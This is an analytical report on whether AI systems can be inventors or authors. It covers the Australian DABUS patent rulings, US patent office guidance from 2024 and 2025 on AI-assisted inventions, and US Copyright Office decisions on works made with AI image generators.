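The judges began with the regulation. The government had introduced it to clarify the applicant's right to a patent, so they reasoned that "inventor" had to mean the same thing there as in section 15. On what they called a natural reading of that section, paragraphs (b), (c) and (d) each cover people whose right to a patent comes from the inventor in (a). Something with no legal identity cannot assign that right to anyone.

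The history of patent law supported the same conclusion. Under the Patents Acts of 1903 and 1952, everyone who could apply for a patent had a claim leading back to an "actual inventor". The committee whose report shaped the 1990 Act did not recommend changing this, and nothing said to Parliament about the new section suggested a change. The judges also looked at older disputes between rival inventors. They conceded that the word "person" in those cases did not settle the matter, because none had involved a machine, but in all of them the courts had assumed that inventions come from human minds.

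The appeal judges repeated a High Court warning against judges choosing a policy they find desirable, attributing it to a statute and then calling it the statute's purpose. They thought Beach had done this. They also noted that several pages of his judgment, on neural networks and drug research, used material that neither side had put in evidence. Thaler's lawyers called the material uncontroversial background, and the judges did not need to decide whether using it was an error.

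### Which reading fits the Act

Beach was right that "inventor" can cover a machine, but that only shows his reading was possible. The word "person" supports the opposing reading less than the Full Court suggested. The judges held that it means a human being in (a), but (a) takes the word from the section's opening line, which applies to all four descriptions and so must also cover the companies that receive patents under (b) and (c). Reading it narrowly for (a) and broadly for the other descriptions requires a further reason.

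Paragraph (c) uses the phrase "from the inventor", and people usually derive title from someone who had it. Beach therefore had to hold that title could come from a source that never had any. He had to reason the same way about section 172, which mentions "an inventor's successor in title". He admitted that this provision might imply an inventor with legal rights, and that other provisions were written on the assumption that the inventor was a person.

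Beach had a stronger argument on (b), which does not mention the inventor. His example of the thief shows that a right to an assignment can exist without any transfer from an inventor. But Thaler could demand an assignment only if he already had a right in the invention, which was the point in dispute. Thaler's lawyers suggested that this right could come from the law of confidence, a more promising source than the law on who owns a cow's calves. The Full Court said little about this except that the first assignment "most naturally" comes from the inventor.

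The 1952 Act contained a similar description but limited it to people who could claim an assignment from one of the other permitted applicants, whose claims all led back to an actual inventor. The 1990 Act dropped that limit. On Beach's reading, the omission opened a new way to obtain a patent, while on the Full Court's it only tidied the wording. The Full Court is more likely to be right about what the legislators meant, since nobody told Parliament in 1990 that it was allowing patents without a human inventor.

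The purpose clause also supports Beach's reasoning less than he thought. Its second sentence requires the patent system to balance the interests of those who produce, own and use technology with those of the public, and each additional patent restricts users. He considered one cost, that machines might swamp the office with applications, and replied that a person would still have to file them. That requirement does not reduce the number of applications. He had no evidence on whether the benefits of additional patents would exceed the costs, and a court reviewing the rejection of a form was unlikely to get any.

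### Why the High Court would not hear the case

Thaler needed the High Court's permission, called special leave, to appeal further. Justices Gordon, Edelman and Gleeson refused it on 11 November 2022, without endorsing the Full Court's reading. Gordon said the case was "not the appropriate vehicle" for the questions it raised.

The problem was that the parties had agreed at the start that Thaler was not the inventor. Patentology explains that, under the Evidence Act 1995, neither side could then bring evidence to contradict an agreed fact. The judges suspected that Thaler might be the inventor after all, but neither side could argue it, and Edelman said that without argument on that point the judges were "groping in the dark". *AI generated inventions remain unpatentable in Australia for now* (2022), by Allens, the firm that acted for Thaler, gives a similar account. The Commissioner's barrister,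 Sophie Goddard, added that Thaler had generated the question himself and that promoting it around the world did not make it one of public importance.

Edelman still saw the problem that had troubled Beach. IPwars' *Thaler (DABUS) is donged Down Under* (2022) quotes him as saying that, if Thaler was not the inventor, there was "a significant hole in the operation of section 15", because an invention could exist without an inventor. He suggested that Thaler could have named himself and let the Commissioner object. Thaler's barrister, David Shavin, replied that this would encourage an inventor to state something he believed was untrue. Thaler later named himself in Britain, while still crediting DABUS, and lost.

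An Australian court could consider the question without him. Under section 138 of the Australian Act, anyone can ask a court to revoke a patent because its owner was not entitled to it, whereas in Britain only someone with their own right to the patent can. A company accused of infringement could therefore argue that no human devised the invention, and the court would have to examine evidence of what the people and the AI system each did. IPwars doubts this will happen often, because outsiders would rarely learn how the invention was made unless a disgruntled former employee told them.

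### The patent questions the judges handed over

When the Commissioner appealed against Beach's ruling in August 2021, IP Australia said the appeal did not reflect any policy position (CGLaw, 2021). Its lawyers had told Beach that Parliament might one day decide to reward the owners of inventive machines, but had not done so yet.

The Full Court said more than the British judges about what such a reform would have to settle. It asked whether the Act should redefine "inventor" to include AI systems and, if so, whether the patent should go to the owner of the machine, the developer, the owner of the copyright in the code, or the person who supplied the data. It also asked whether an invention should have to clear a higher standard than being non-obvious to a skilled human. The judges thought these questions needed attention "with some urgency". This was a clear referral, though the judges named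 no minister, agency or deadline.

After the High Court refused to hear the appeal, IPwars noted that the Commissioner had announced no change of practice. She had won, so she had no reason to change it. Patentology called for an inquiry with public consultation before any reform, which suggests that its author knew of no such inquiry. No document discussed here shows a government review prompted by the case. Such a review would be good evidence of influence. The copyright papers that follow don't show whether IP Australia has studied AI inventors since.

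### Copyright in AI output

Australian courts had considered the lack of a human author in copyright law years before DABUS. In 2010 the Full Federal Court denied copyright to telephone directories that a computerised system had largely compiled, in a case between Telstra and Phone Directories Company that Gordon had heard at trial. In the DABUS case, the Commissioner drew an analogy to copyright. Beach found it unhelpful because copyright law expressly involves human authors and patent law, in his view, did not.

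The government began its current work on copyright and AI in December 2023, when Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus announced a reference group of creators, technology companies, libraries, broadcasters and academics. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)*, the group resulted from ministerial roundtables held that year. It first discussed the use of copyright works to train AI systems and how open developers should be about that use. AI output became a priority only in October 2025.

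The new Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, set out three topics that month: licences for AI training, the status of material that people produce with AI, and cheaper ways to enforce copyright. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she described the second as a chance to "clarify or update" the law. Her phrase for the material, "generated through the use of AI", covers both AI-generated and AI-assisted works, although copyright law treats them very differently.

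The consultation paper that followed explained how existing law might protect AI output and asked whether that law needed amending. According to Thomson Geer's *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025), the government wanted the law to reflect deliberate choices about which skill and effort to reward when a person works with AI. It also invited solutions that would not require legislation. The industry body AIIA (2025) described AI as a tool that supports human creativity and asked for clarification to reassure creators that using it does not undermine their rights. Such a clarification would help people who create works with AI, but it would not change the legal position of a machine like DABUS.

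The consultation ended in December 2025. IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities* records that the results are informing the department's advice to government. It also describes the Copyright Amendment Bill 2026, which Parliament passed on 31 March. The bill covers online teaching and works whose owners cannot be found, but not AI authorship. Both the bill and the reference group came out of the 2023 roundtables, so those meetings have already led to a statute, which the DABUS litigation has not.

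### The proposal that drew protests in 2026

The AI copyright plan that Australian and foreign creators opposed in November 2026 concerns training data, not authorship. Rowland had ruled out an exception that would let developers train on copyright works for free, and in July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that using artists' work without their control was theft. In September, ministers were reportedly considering other ways to let developers train without negotiating with each copyright owner.

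According to News/Media Alliance (2026), one idea would protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of licensing deals. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) lists a statutory licence, an extended collective licence and licensing quotas. Under an extended collective licence, a collecting society grants permission on behalf of owners who never joined it, unless they opt out. All 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance signed a letter against an opt-out (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) reports on a petition campaign with the slogan "Not theirs to take".

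The government had released no draft law by 2 November, and Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* predicts one in early 2027. Any of these schemes could operate whether or not the law recognised an author for the trained system's output, so ministers could settle the dispute without addressing authorship.

### What remained of Beach's ruling

The Full Court restored the original refusal before IP Australia could examine the invention under Beach's order. A later judgment still cited his passages on grammar and purpose alongside the Full Court's answer, according to vLex's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), a database entry for the Full Court's decision. That judgment is almost certainly the New Zealand High Court's of March 2023, in which Thaler also lost. His lawyers had earlier relied on Lord Justice Birss's British dissent when they defended Beach's ruling on appeal. At its 2022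 forum for judges, the World Intellectual Property Organization summarised the Full Court's decision rather than Beach's, as WIPO's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022) shows.

No policy document shows that the DABUS rulings had an effect. The rulings do not appear in the department's history of the reference group, Rowland's announcement or IP Australia's account of the copyright work. The department says the group came out of the 2023 roundtables.

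Beach's ruling most clearly influenced the judges who overturned it. He had warned that if a machine could not be an inventor, nobody could patent what an AI system devised. The Full Court rejected that premise because whether a person counts as an inventor is a question of law, which the parties could not settle by agreement. It left open whether Thaler might have been the inventor because he owned the code and the computer and paid the running costs.

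## How did the US inventorship ruling become patent office guidance?

In the United States, unlike in Australia, official policy cites the DABUS ruling. The US Patent and Trademark Office relied on it in its February 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventions. The office relied on it again in November 2025, when it replaced that guidance with a different test, although neither the ruling nor the statute had changed.

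### The refusal and the word "individual"

Thaler filed his American applications in July 2019. He entered "[DABUS]" as the inventor's given name and "(Invention generated by artificial intelligence)" as the family name. The USPTO asked for the inventor's legal name, and he spent months trying to have that request withdrawn. The office issued its final refusal, *Decision on Petition* (2020), on 22 April 2020.

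The office relied partly on the Patent Act, which defines the inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. It also relied on conception, which the Federal Circuit, the national patent appeals court, had described in 1994 as a mental act in which the inventor forms a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The same court had said in 1993 and 2013, in cases about a company and a state, that only natural persons can be inventors. The office reasoned that a machine, like a corporation, could not perform a mental act.

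Thaler complained that the office was forcing applicants to name a person who had invented nothing. The office replied that naming such a person would also break the law, so an applicant whose invention had no human inventor could not complete the form. It said Thaler's arguments about incentives were a matter for Congress.

A federal trial court agreed with the office in 2021. Thaler appealed, and on 5 August 2022 a three-judge panel of the Federal Circuit ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Justice Beach had found no definition of "inventor" in the Australian statute, but Congress had added one to the US statute in 2011. It defines an inventor as an "individual", so Judge Stark's opinion is mostly about what that word means.

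The Patent Act does not define "individual". In 2012, in a case about a different statute, the Supreme Court held that the word means a human being in a statute unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Dictionary Act, which defines common words for all federal statutes, lists companies and associations "as well as individuals", which suggests that an individual is not an artificial body. Stark found no sign that Congress meant something else in patent law, and the Patent Act's wording supported the human meaning. An inventor must swear that he or she believes "himself or herself" to be the original inventor, and the Act never uses "itself".

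Thaler pointed to section 101, which says that "whoever" invents something may obtain a patent. Elsewhere in the Act, "whoever" includes companies. Stark agreed that the word is broad, although the office had at first treated it as a sign that inventors are human. But section 101 makes patents subject to the Act's other conditions, including the definition of an inventor. Thaler also cited a provision that how an invention was made does not affect whether it is patentable. Stark answered that this provision concerns obviousness and does not override the definition of an inventor. He called Thaler's policy arguments speculative.

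Stark did not explain in the opinion how much a person must do to be an inventor. Thaler said that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention, the office did not dispute it, and the court decided the case on that assumption. Stark added that the court was not deciding whether people could patent "inventions made by human beings with the assistance of AI", which was the question that mattered to nearly everybody who uses AI in research.

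### February 2024: a significant human contribution

The USPTO had been asking the public about AI inventions since August 2019, a month after Thaler filed and three years before the appeal ruling. After the ruling it asked 11 more questions, nearly all about inventorship, and received 69 written comments. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 then gave the office 120 days to publish guidance on inventorship with worked examples. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) appeared on 13 February.

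The guidance starts from *Thaler v. Vidal*. The Patent Act defines a joint inventor as "any 1 of the individuals" who made a joint invention, so the office concluded that an AI system cannot be a joint inventor either. The court had not needed to decide this because Thaler's forms listed DABUS as the only inventor, but there is little reason to read "individual" differently one subsection later.

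The office then reasoned that a person who invents with AI can still get a patent. The Act requires an applicant to name the people who invented, whatever tools they used. Even if an AI system did something that would make a person a joint inventor if a person had done it, the patent could still be valid with only the human named.

How much the human had to do was the hard part, and the ruling gave no answer. The office borrowed one from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 Federal Circuit case about joint inventors. Under the Pannu factors, each person who claims to be a joint inventor must:

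1. contribute in some significant way to conceiving the invention or putting it into working form
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention
3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventors

Anyone who fails one of the *Pannu* factors is not an inventor. Courts had generally used the factors to decide credit among people who had worked together. The patent office wrote that "it follows" that one person working alone with an AI system must satisfy them too, but this does not follow from the ruling or from *Pannu*. The office was treating the AI system like a second collaborator, whose share of the work could leave the human with too little to qualify as an inventor.

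The patent office openly gave policy reasons for its guidance. It argued that patents exist to reward human ingenuity, and that patents on things people did not invent could hinder later human inventors. To support the point that machines need no incentives, it quoted a trial court's 2023 copyright ruling against Thaler.

The test applied to each claim separately. Claims are the numbered sentences at the end of a patent that define what the owner can stop others from doing. If no person had contributed significantly to a claim, the examiner was to reject it, and the applicant had to cancel or amend it.

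The office added five principles to help examiners. Using an AI system does not disqualify a person as an inventor. Giving the system a problem to solve is not enough to qualify, though a person may contribute by building a prompt to draw out a particular solution. Recognising a good output, or merely making what it describes, is not necessarily enough either, though a person who improves on the output may be an inventor. Someone who designs or trains a system for a specific problem may be an inventor of what it produces, but owning or overseeing a system does not make anyone an inventor.

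### November 2025: a tool like any other

According to Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025), the new inventorship guidance carries out President Trump's order that agencies review the previous administration's AI policies. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdraws the old guidance completely and replaces its nine pages in the official gazette with two.

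The office now argues that the Pannu factors are used to decide which of several people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, as *Thaler v. Vidal* confirmed, so when one person works with AI "there is no joint inventorship question to analyze". The examiner asks only whether that person conceived the invention, as with any other invention. If several people worked with AI, the Pannu factors still apply among them.

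The patent office treats AI systems as instruments comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases, though it accepts that they may "generate ideas". It relies on a 1985 ruling that inventors can use the "services, ideas, and aid of others" and keep their right to a patent.

The new test is formally stricter for a lone inventor, who must now have conceived the whole claimed invention, whereas in 2024 she needed only a significant share in the conception. In practice it is probably easier to pass, because the AI system's contribution no longer counts against hers and the guidance has dropped the principles about merely recognising an output. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the Patent Docs blog, note that both versions rest on already settled case law, and attribute the change to the new administration. They expect examiners to read the same cases more flexibly and more in favour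 of granting patents.

Goldstein and Holman (2026), in *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, call the patent office's description of AI as a tool a legal fiction. They argue that the office has confused who conceived an invention with whom the law allows an applicant to name as its inventor. The court in *Thaler v. Vidal* decided only the question of naming. The criticism is fair, because the court assumed that a machine had made the inventions with no human conception, so its ruling cannot show that AI systems are always tools.

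The table separates what the office took from the courts from what it chose.

| Point | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors must be human | Yes | Yes | *Thaler v. Vidal*, and earlier rulings |
| AI can be a joint inventor | No | No | Office's inference from *Thaler v. Vidal* |
| Test for one person using AI | Significant contribution under the Pannu factors | Conception of the whole claim | 2024: office policy. 2025: the courts' older test |
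| How to treat AI's contribution | It may leave no human inventor | As the output of a tool | Office policy |

The patent office used the same ruling to support two different inventorship tests, so the ruling cannot have required either one. It did settle that patent applications could not name AI systems as inventors, which was already the office's position.

### A chemist and fifty molecules

Suppose a chemist wants to block a protein involved in a disease. She asks an AI system for molecules that should block it and receives fifty. She picks one, makes it, and finds in a laboratory test that it blocks the protein. She then applies for a patent with a single claim, to the molecule itself.

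In 2024, an examiner who knew all this would have asked what she contributed to that claim. Choosing the protein and asking for molecules that block it only set a research goal, which did not count as a contribution unless she worded the request to elicit a particular solution. Picking a promising molecule was weak evidence of a contribution, especially if any competent chemist would have seen its promise. Making the molecule, which patent lawyers call reduction to practice, does not by itself make someone an inventor.

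The test result is her best argument. In unpredictable fields, courts accept that an inventor may have no definite idea of a compound until an experiment succeeds. The office therefore allowed that a successful experiment on an AI system's output could, in certain situations, be a significant contribution. The argument is weaker if the system's predictions are so reliable that she had good reason to expect success. Her case would have been much stronger if she had altered the molecule to make it work better. She could also have claimed a method of treatment that she devised herself, and that claim might have survived even if the claim to the molecule failed.

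The office's 2024 examples included a similar case, in which a professor named Marisa looks for a prostate cancer drug. Patents4Life's *Patent Office Releases Role of AI in Inventorship Determinations* describes one scenario, in which an existing AI system measures how 20,000 known compounds bind to the target and Marisa selects the six best for further work. In the other scenario, according to the USPTO, people build and train a system that creates a new compound, which makes the principle about designing a system for a specific problem relevant. Inventorship of the fifty molecules is harder for the chemist to establish than in either scenario, because the system proposed the structures and she did not build it.

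Under the 2025 guidance, the examiner would ask whether she conceived the molecule. She had not conceived it when she typed her request, because she had only a goal. Once she had read the list, she knew the molecule's exact structure. If a chemist of ordinary skill could make it without extensive research, she arguably met the definition of conception. The guidance does not tell the examiner to discount her knowledge because the structure came from an AI system.

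If a colleague had given the chemist the same list, the law would treat the colleague, not the chemist, as the one who conceived the molecules. The 2024 guidance cited a 2010 ruling that understanding and appreciating someone else's invention is not conception, but the 2025 guidance omits it. Classing the AI system as a tool means there is no rival inventor, but it does not explain how the chemist formed in her own mind an idea she received complete. A court could accept the patent office's view or decide that nobody conceived the molecules.

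IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) suggests that she might persuade a court by explaining why this molecule works and the others do not, which would show the kind of understanding that conception requires. The evidence is the 49 molecules she rejected and her reasons for rejecting them, which companies often throw away. This evidence does little for her if she took the system's top-ranked candidate instead of using her own judgment.

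In most applications, the examiner would never learn what AI contributed. Under both versions of the guidance, the office presumes that the people named on the application form are the inventors, and in 2024 it said that applicants would rarely need to submit information about inventorship. Bloomberg Law's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* says the current guidance works for one inventor using one tool but doesn't account for differences between AI models or the teamwork common in drug research.

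### Why a court can ignore the guidance

In 2024 the patent office stated that its guidance does not have the force of law, and that applicants can challenge a rejection only under the statute and case law. Courts decide for themselves what a statute means, as the Federal Circuit did in *Thaler v. Vidal*. A chemist whose application passes under the 2025 guidance could therefore lose her patent years later if she sues a competitor who argues that she was not the inventor.

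In the United States, as in Australia, an accused infringer can challenge a patent by disputing who invented it. One did so successfully in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc*, a binding Federal Circuit precedent of 2 April 2026 that did not involve AI. Fortress owned two patents on ready-assembled cable railing panels and had named only its own people as inventors. During the lawsuit it conceded that Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, who worked for a Chinese supplier, were also inventors. They had suggested changes to the mechanism that tightens the cables.

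Section 256 of the Patent Act gives an owner two ways to correct such a mistake. The office can correct it if everyone involved applies, or a court can after giving notice and a hearing to "all parties concerned". Fortress found Lin, but Huang had left his employer years earlier and nobody could trace him. The judges held that Huang was a party concerned whether or not he had money at stake, because being named as an inventor has consequences he was entitled to contest. The court could not correct the patents without notifying him, and a patent that names the wrong inventors is invalid if it cannot be corrected.

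Fortress Iron asked for a rehearing in May. Its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argued that Huang's rights had passed to his employer and then to Fortress, and that the ruling therefore gave people with no remaining interest a veto over patents. Fortress also disclosed that it had looked for Huang again after losing and found him.

Several lawyers have applied the ruling to AI. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* argues that contributing to a single claim can make someone a joint inventor, so an AI system that helped to conceive one claim might be an omitted inventor. The patent would then be invalid, because nobody could add the AI system as an inventor. Goldstein and Holman warn of the same problem.

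The text of the Act does not support the argument that a patent is invalid because it omits an AI system as an inventor. The definition on which *Fortress Iron* relied requires an applicant to name all "the individuals" who invented, and after *Thaler v. Vidal* an AI system is not an individual. An application that names every human inventor is therefore complete. The court's concern for Huang does not apply either, since a machine has no interest in being heard. The argument works only if a court first decides that the human did too little to count as conception, and that finding would put the patent at risk even without *Fortress Iron*.

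A claim that no human conceived is the more serious danger, because nobody can be correctly named as its inventor. According to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the law firm Nixon Peabody reads *Fortress Iron* as suggesting that one such claim could invalidate the whole patent, including claims that people did invent. The judges did not decide that, because the missing inventor in their case was a man whose contribution was undisputed. But the 2024 guidance had already treated inventorship as improper in any patent that contained such a claim, and a patent's owner may find the defect hard to repair once the patent is in court.

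The rules of proof give patent owners some protection. Courts presume that a patent is valid, and a challenger must prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard. As IPWatchdog points out, records too thin to show who conceived an invention are usually also too thin to show that the named inventor did not. The protection is weaker in practice because pre-trial disclosure can reveal what happened, as it did with Lin and Huang. Buyers and licensees checking a patent also don't have to presume that it is valid.

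No American judge had ruled on the patent office's approach of treating AI as a tool when Nixon Peabody wrote its warning, which the Taiwanese report summarised on 14 November 2026. Thaler's applications could not produce such a ruling, because he insisted that he had contributed nothing. A ruling will probably have to come from an ordinary infringement suit in which the patent owner claims to have invented with AI and the defendant obtains the prompts and outputs. The judges would have to weigh the human's work against evidence of what the system did, which *Thaler v. Vidal* did not require.

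### A proposal for Congress

Congress could settle the matter by changing the definition of "inventor", as Goldstein and Holman propose in a law review article. In the version their law firm, Sterne Kessler, posted as *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, they suggest replacing "individual" with "inventive entity", dropping the inventor's oath, and letting the legal or equitable owner of an invention apply without naming an inventor. They argue that without such a change drug companies will hold invalid patents or keep their discoveries secret.

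The result would resemble the system that Lord Justice Birss thought Britain already had. The chemist would not have to argue about conception. But Congress would have to decide who owns a molecule that nobody conceived, because American law now traces ownership back to the inventor. The chemist, her employer and the company that built the AI system could each have a claim. The proposal would also abandon the patent office's 2024 aim of keeping patents for things that people invent.

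## Who made the US human-authorship rule, the courts or the Copyright Office?

The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", but the Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author". The rule that copyright protects only works with a human author therefore had to come from elsewhere. The US Copyright Office applied this human-authorship requirement long before anyone sued over AI, and courts confirmed it in 2023 and 2025. Those courts considered only a machine that supposedly worked alone. The Office has also decided how much a person must contribute when using AI, but no court has yet ruled on that.

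### The rule before AI

Lawyers on both sides of the AI disputes begin with *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). A company that had copied a photographic portrait argued that a camera only records what is in front of it. The Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and upheld the photographer's copyright because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Nobody doubted that he was human, so the Court was deciding what a person must do with a machine to be the author of the result.

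The U.S. Copyright Office faced the same question about computers in the 1960s. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) quotes the annual report for 1965 by Abraham Kaminstein, who then headed the Office as Register of Copyrights. He wrote that the crucial question "appears to be" whether the computer was merely an assisting instrument or whether the elements of authorship "were actually conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". Barbara Ringer, who ran the examining division, added that the Office could not refuse a work merely because somebody had used a computer to make it.

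The Office carried this approach into its Compendium, the manual its examiners follow. Under the 2021 edition, they must refuse a claim if a human being did not create the work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit over an AI picture, traces the standard back through the 1984 and 1973 editions.

Courts took up non-human authorship later, in cases that did not involve computers. In 1997 an appeals court considered a book that its publishers attributed to spirits. It held that copyright does not protect the creations of divine beings, but that people's selection and arrangement of the revelations could qualify. In 2011 another appeals court refused copyright in a wildflower garden because authors must be human. In 2018 a court ruled that a monkey could not sue over photographs it had taken, without deciding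 whether the monkey was their author.

By the time Thaler applied, courts had said that authors must be human, but only the Office had said how that rule might apply to a computer. Kaminstein had addressed this tentatively, framing it as a question and using the word "appears".

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture he later submitted in India, and listed a system he called the Creativity Machine as its author. The Copyright Office's Review Board, the last stage of appeal inside the Office, refused registration on 14 February 2022, almost six months before the Federal Circuit ruled against him in his patent case. He then sued Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights.

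Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal trial court in Washington, upheld the refusal on 18 August 2023. She read the 1976 Act as requiring an originator capable of intellectual, creative or artistic labour, and held that the originator must be human. She called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright".

The D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) affirmed the district court's decision on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett, writing for a panel of three, interpreted "author" by looking at the provisions around it, as British and Australian judges had done with "inventor". The usual term of copyright depends on when the author dies, and a widow, widower, children or grandchildren can then exercise some of the author's rights. An application must give the author's nationality or domicile. Many such provisions make sense only if the author is human. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit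 Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) quotes her conclusion that the Act makes humanity "a necessary condition for authorship".

Millett also cited Kaminstein's report and the 1973 Compendium, both older than the Act she was interpreting. On this point the court drew on the Office, which had adopted the rule without a court telling it to.

Thaler's application claimed no human contribution, so the court had no reason to ask how much would have been enough. He argued in court that he was the author because he had built and used the Creativity Machine. He had not pursued this argument before the Copyright Office, and the judges declined to consider it because, as Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) explains, he had waived it. They also left open whether the Constitution requires human authors, and therefore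 whether Congress could protect AI-generated works.

The argument Thaler waived was probably the more interesting one, and the Copyright Office has not ruled it out. When the Office later refused to register a picture by an artist who had used someone else's AI system, it did not consider whether developing a system or choosing its training material could make a person the author, because the artist did not claim to have developed the system. India's Registrar of Copyrights has since found that Thaler caused the picture in his US case to exist by doing those things.

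The scholarly comment *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, published by Wolters Kluwer, welcomes the ruling but predicts that its practical effect "will be thin". That seems right, because an applicant can avoid the rule by naming a person as the author. The applicant's concern is then whether that person contributed enough to count as the author.

Thaler asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 12 May 2025, and no judge had asked for a vote. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

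The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler's case leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in force but does not decide whether AI output can have copyright. The Court takes a case only if at least four of its nine justices want to hear it, and it usually gives no reasons for turning one down. The justices may agree with the D.C. Circuit's decision, think it wrong but not worth their time yet, or be waiting for a case with better facts, which is the reason Australia's High Court gave for refusing to hear Thaler. The D.C. Circuit's ruling binds trial judges in Washington, D.C. Judges in Colorado and California, where artists have brought two newer cases, may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

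### What the Office registers

While Thaler was litigating over a work made by a machine alone, the Office had to deal with people who had used AI and wanted copyright in the result.

Kristina Kashtanova wrote a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and made its pictures with Midjourney, which generates images from written prompts. The Office registered the book, then discovered that the application had not mentioned Midjourney and began proceedings to cancel the registration. Kashtanova described trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts", but on 21 February 2023 the Office decided that this did not make Kashtanova the author of the images. It issued a new registration covering the text and the way Kashtanova had selected the images and arranged them with the text. The 1997 court had reached much the same result for the book of revelations.

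The Office published general guidance three weeks later, on 16 March 2023. Under this guidance, the Office asks Kaminstein's question about each work and decides case by case, according to how the AI system operates and how the applicant used it. The Office compares a user who writes prompts to someone who commissions an artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

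Applicants must disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. A few words on the form are enough, such as "images generated by artificial intelligence". The Office then registers whatever the person contributed. Howell ruled five months after this guidance, so no judgment about AI authorship can have caused it.

Jason Allen refused to exclude any AI-generated material from his copyright claim. On 21 September 2022 he had applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, without mentioning AI on the form. The Office knew from news coverage that he had used the AI image generator Midjourney, and asked how he had made the picture. Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney produced four images. He picked one, had the system produce four variations on it, and chose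 again. He then retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it with another AI program.

The examiner accepted that Allen's retouching had "added new creative authorship" and offered to register that part if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. He declined, and the Office refused to register the work. It upheld the refusal both times he requested reconsideration.

Ankit Sahni had a better claim to have contributed to the picture himself. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023), he photographed a sunset over a building, loaded the photograph into an AI painting app called RAGHAV, added Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style to copy, and chose a number for the strength of the effect. He did not alter the output.

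The Review Board held that RAGHAV, not Sahni, had decided how to combine the two images. It treated the choice of Van Gogh's style as an unprotected idea and the choice of one number as too trivial to count. The photograph did not help him either, because the Board regarded the new picture as a derivative work, meaning one based on an earlier work, and in such cases it considers only what the applicant has added. It told Sahni that he could apply to register the photograph by itself.

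Sahni's own statements weakened his application. His form listed RAGHAV as a co-author, and he explained that its contribution was "distinct, disparate and independent" from his. When the Office refused, he asked to remove RAGHAV from the form and described it as a tool like a camera. Thaler tried a similar change of position on British patent forms, also without success.

In January 2025, the Office registered a picture made entirely of AI-generated material. Kent Keirsey, the head of Invoke, which makes AI software for artists, started *A Single Piece of American Cheese* from one generated image. He then repeatedly marked parts of it, had the software redraw only those parts (a technique called inpainting), and picked the result he wanted. Invoke counted about 35 such edits. The Office first refused registration, but granted it after Invoke showed how Keirsey had made the picture. The registration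 covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material.

| Work | Human input the applicant described | What the Office registered |
|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn* (decision 2023) | Text, page layouts, hundreds or thousands of prompts, some image edits | Text, and the selection and arrangement of text and images |
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023) | At least 624 prompts, choice among outputs, retouching | Nothing; it had offered to register the retouching |
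| *SURYAST* (2023) | Own photograph, choice of style image, one number | Nothing; it invited a separate application for the photograph |
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* (2025) | About 35 edits to chosen parts of the image | Selection, coordination and arrangement |

Keirsey and Allen both selected from what an AI system offered. Keirsey could show his choices region by region in the finished picture, and he claimed only those choices. Allen could only accept or reject each Midjourney image as a whole, and he claimed the entire picture. The Office can therefore explain the different results, though an artist might reasonably wonder why choosing 35 patches counts as authorship when choosing one image out of thousands does not. The Office answers that copyright has long protected arrangements, such as anthologies, without protecting the things arranged.

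Most applicants take the Office's offer. When it refused Sahni in December 2023, the Office had registered about 100 works with disclaimed AI material that year. It counted hundreds by January 2025 and thousands in its January 2026 court filing.

### The 2025 report

In August 2023 the Office had asked the public whether copyright could and should cover AI-generated material. It received more than 10,000 comments on this and other AI topics, from 67 countries. About half dealt with copyright in AI output. Most of those commenters agreed that existing law was adequate and that works made wholly by AI had no copyright, but they disagreed about works to which a person had contributed.

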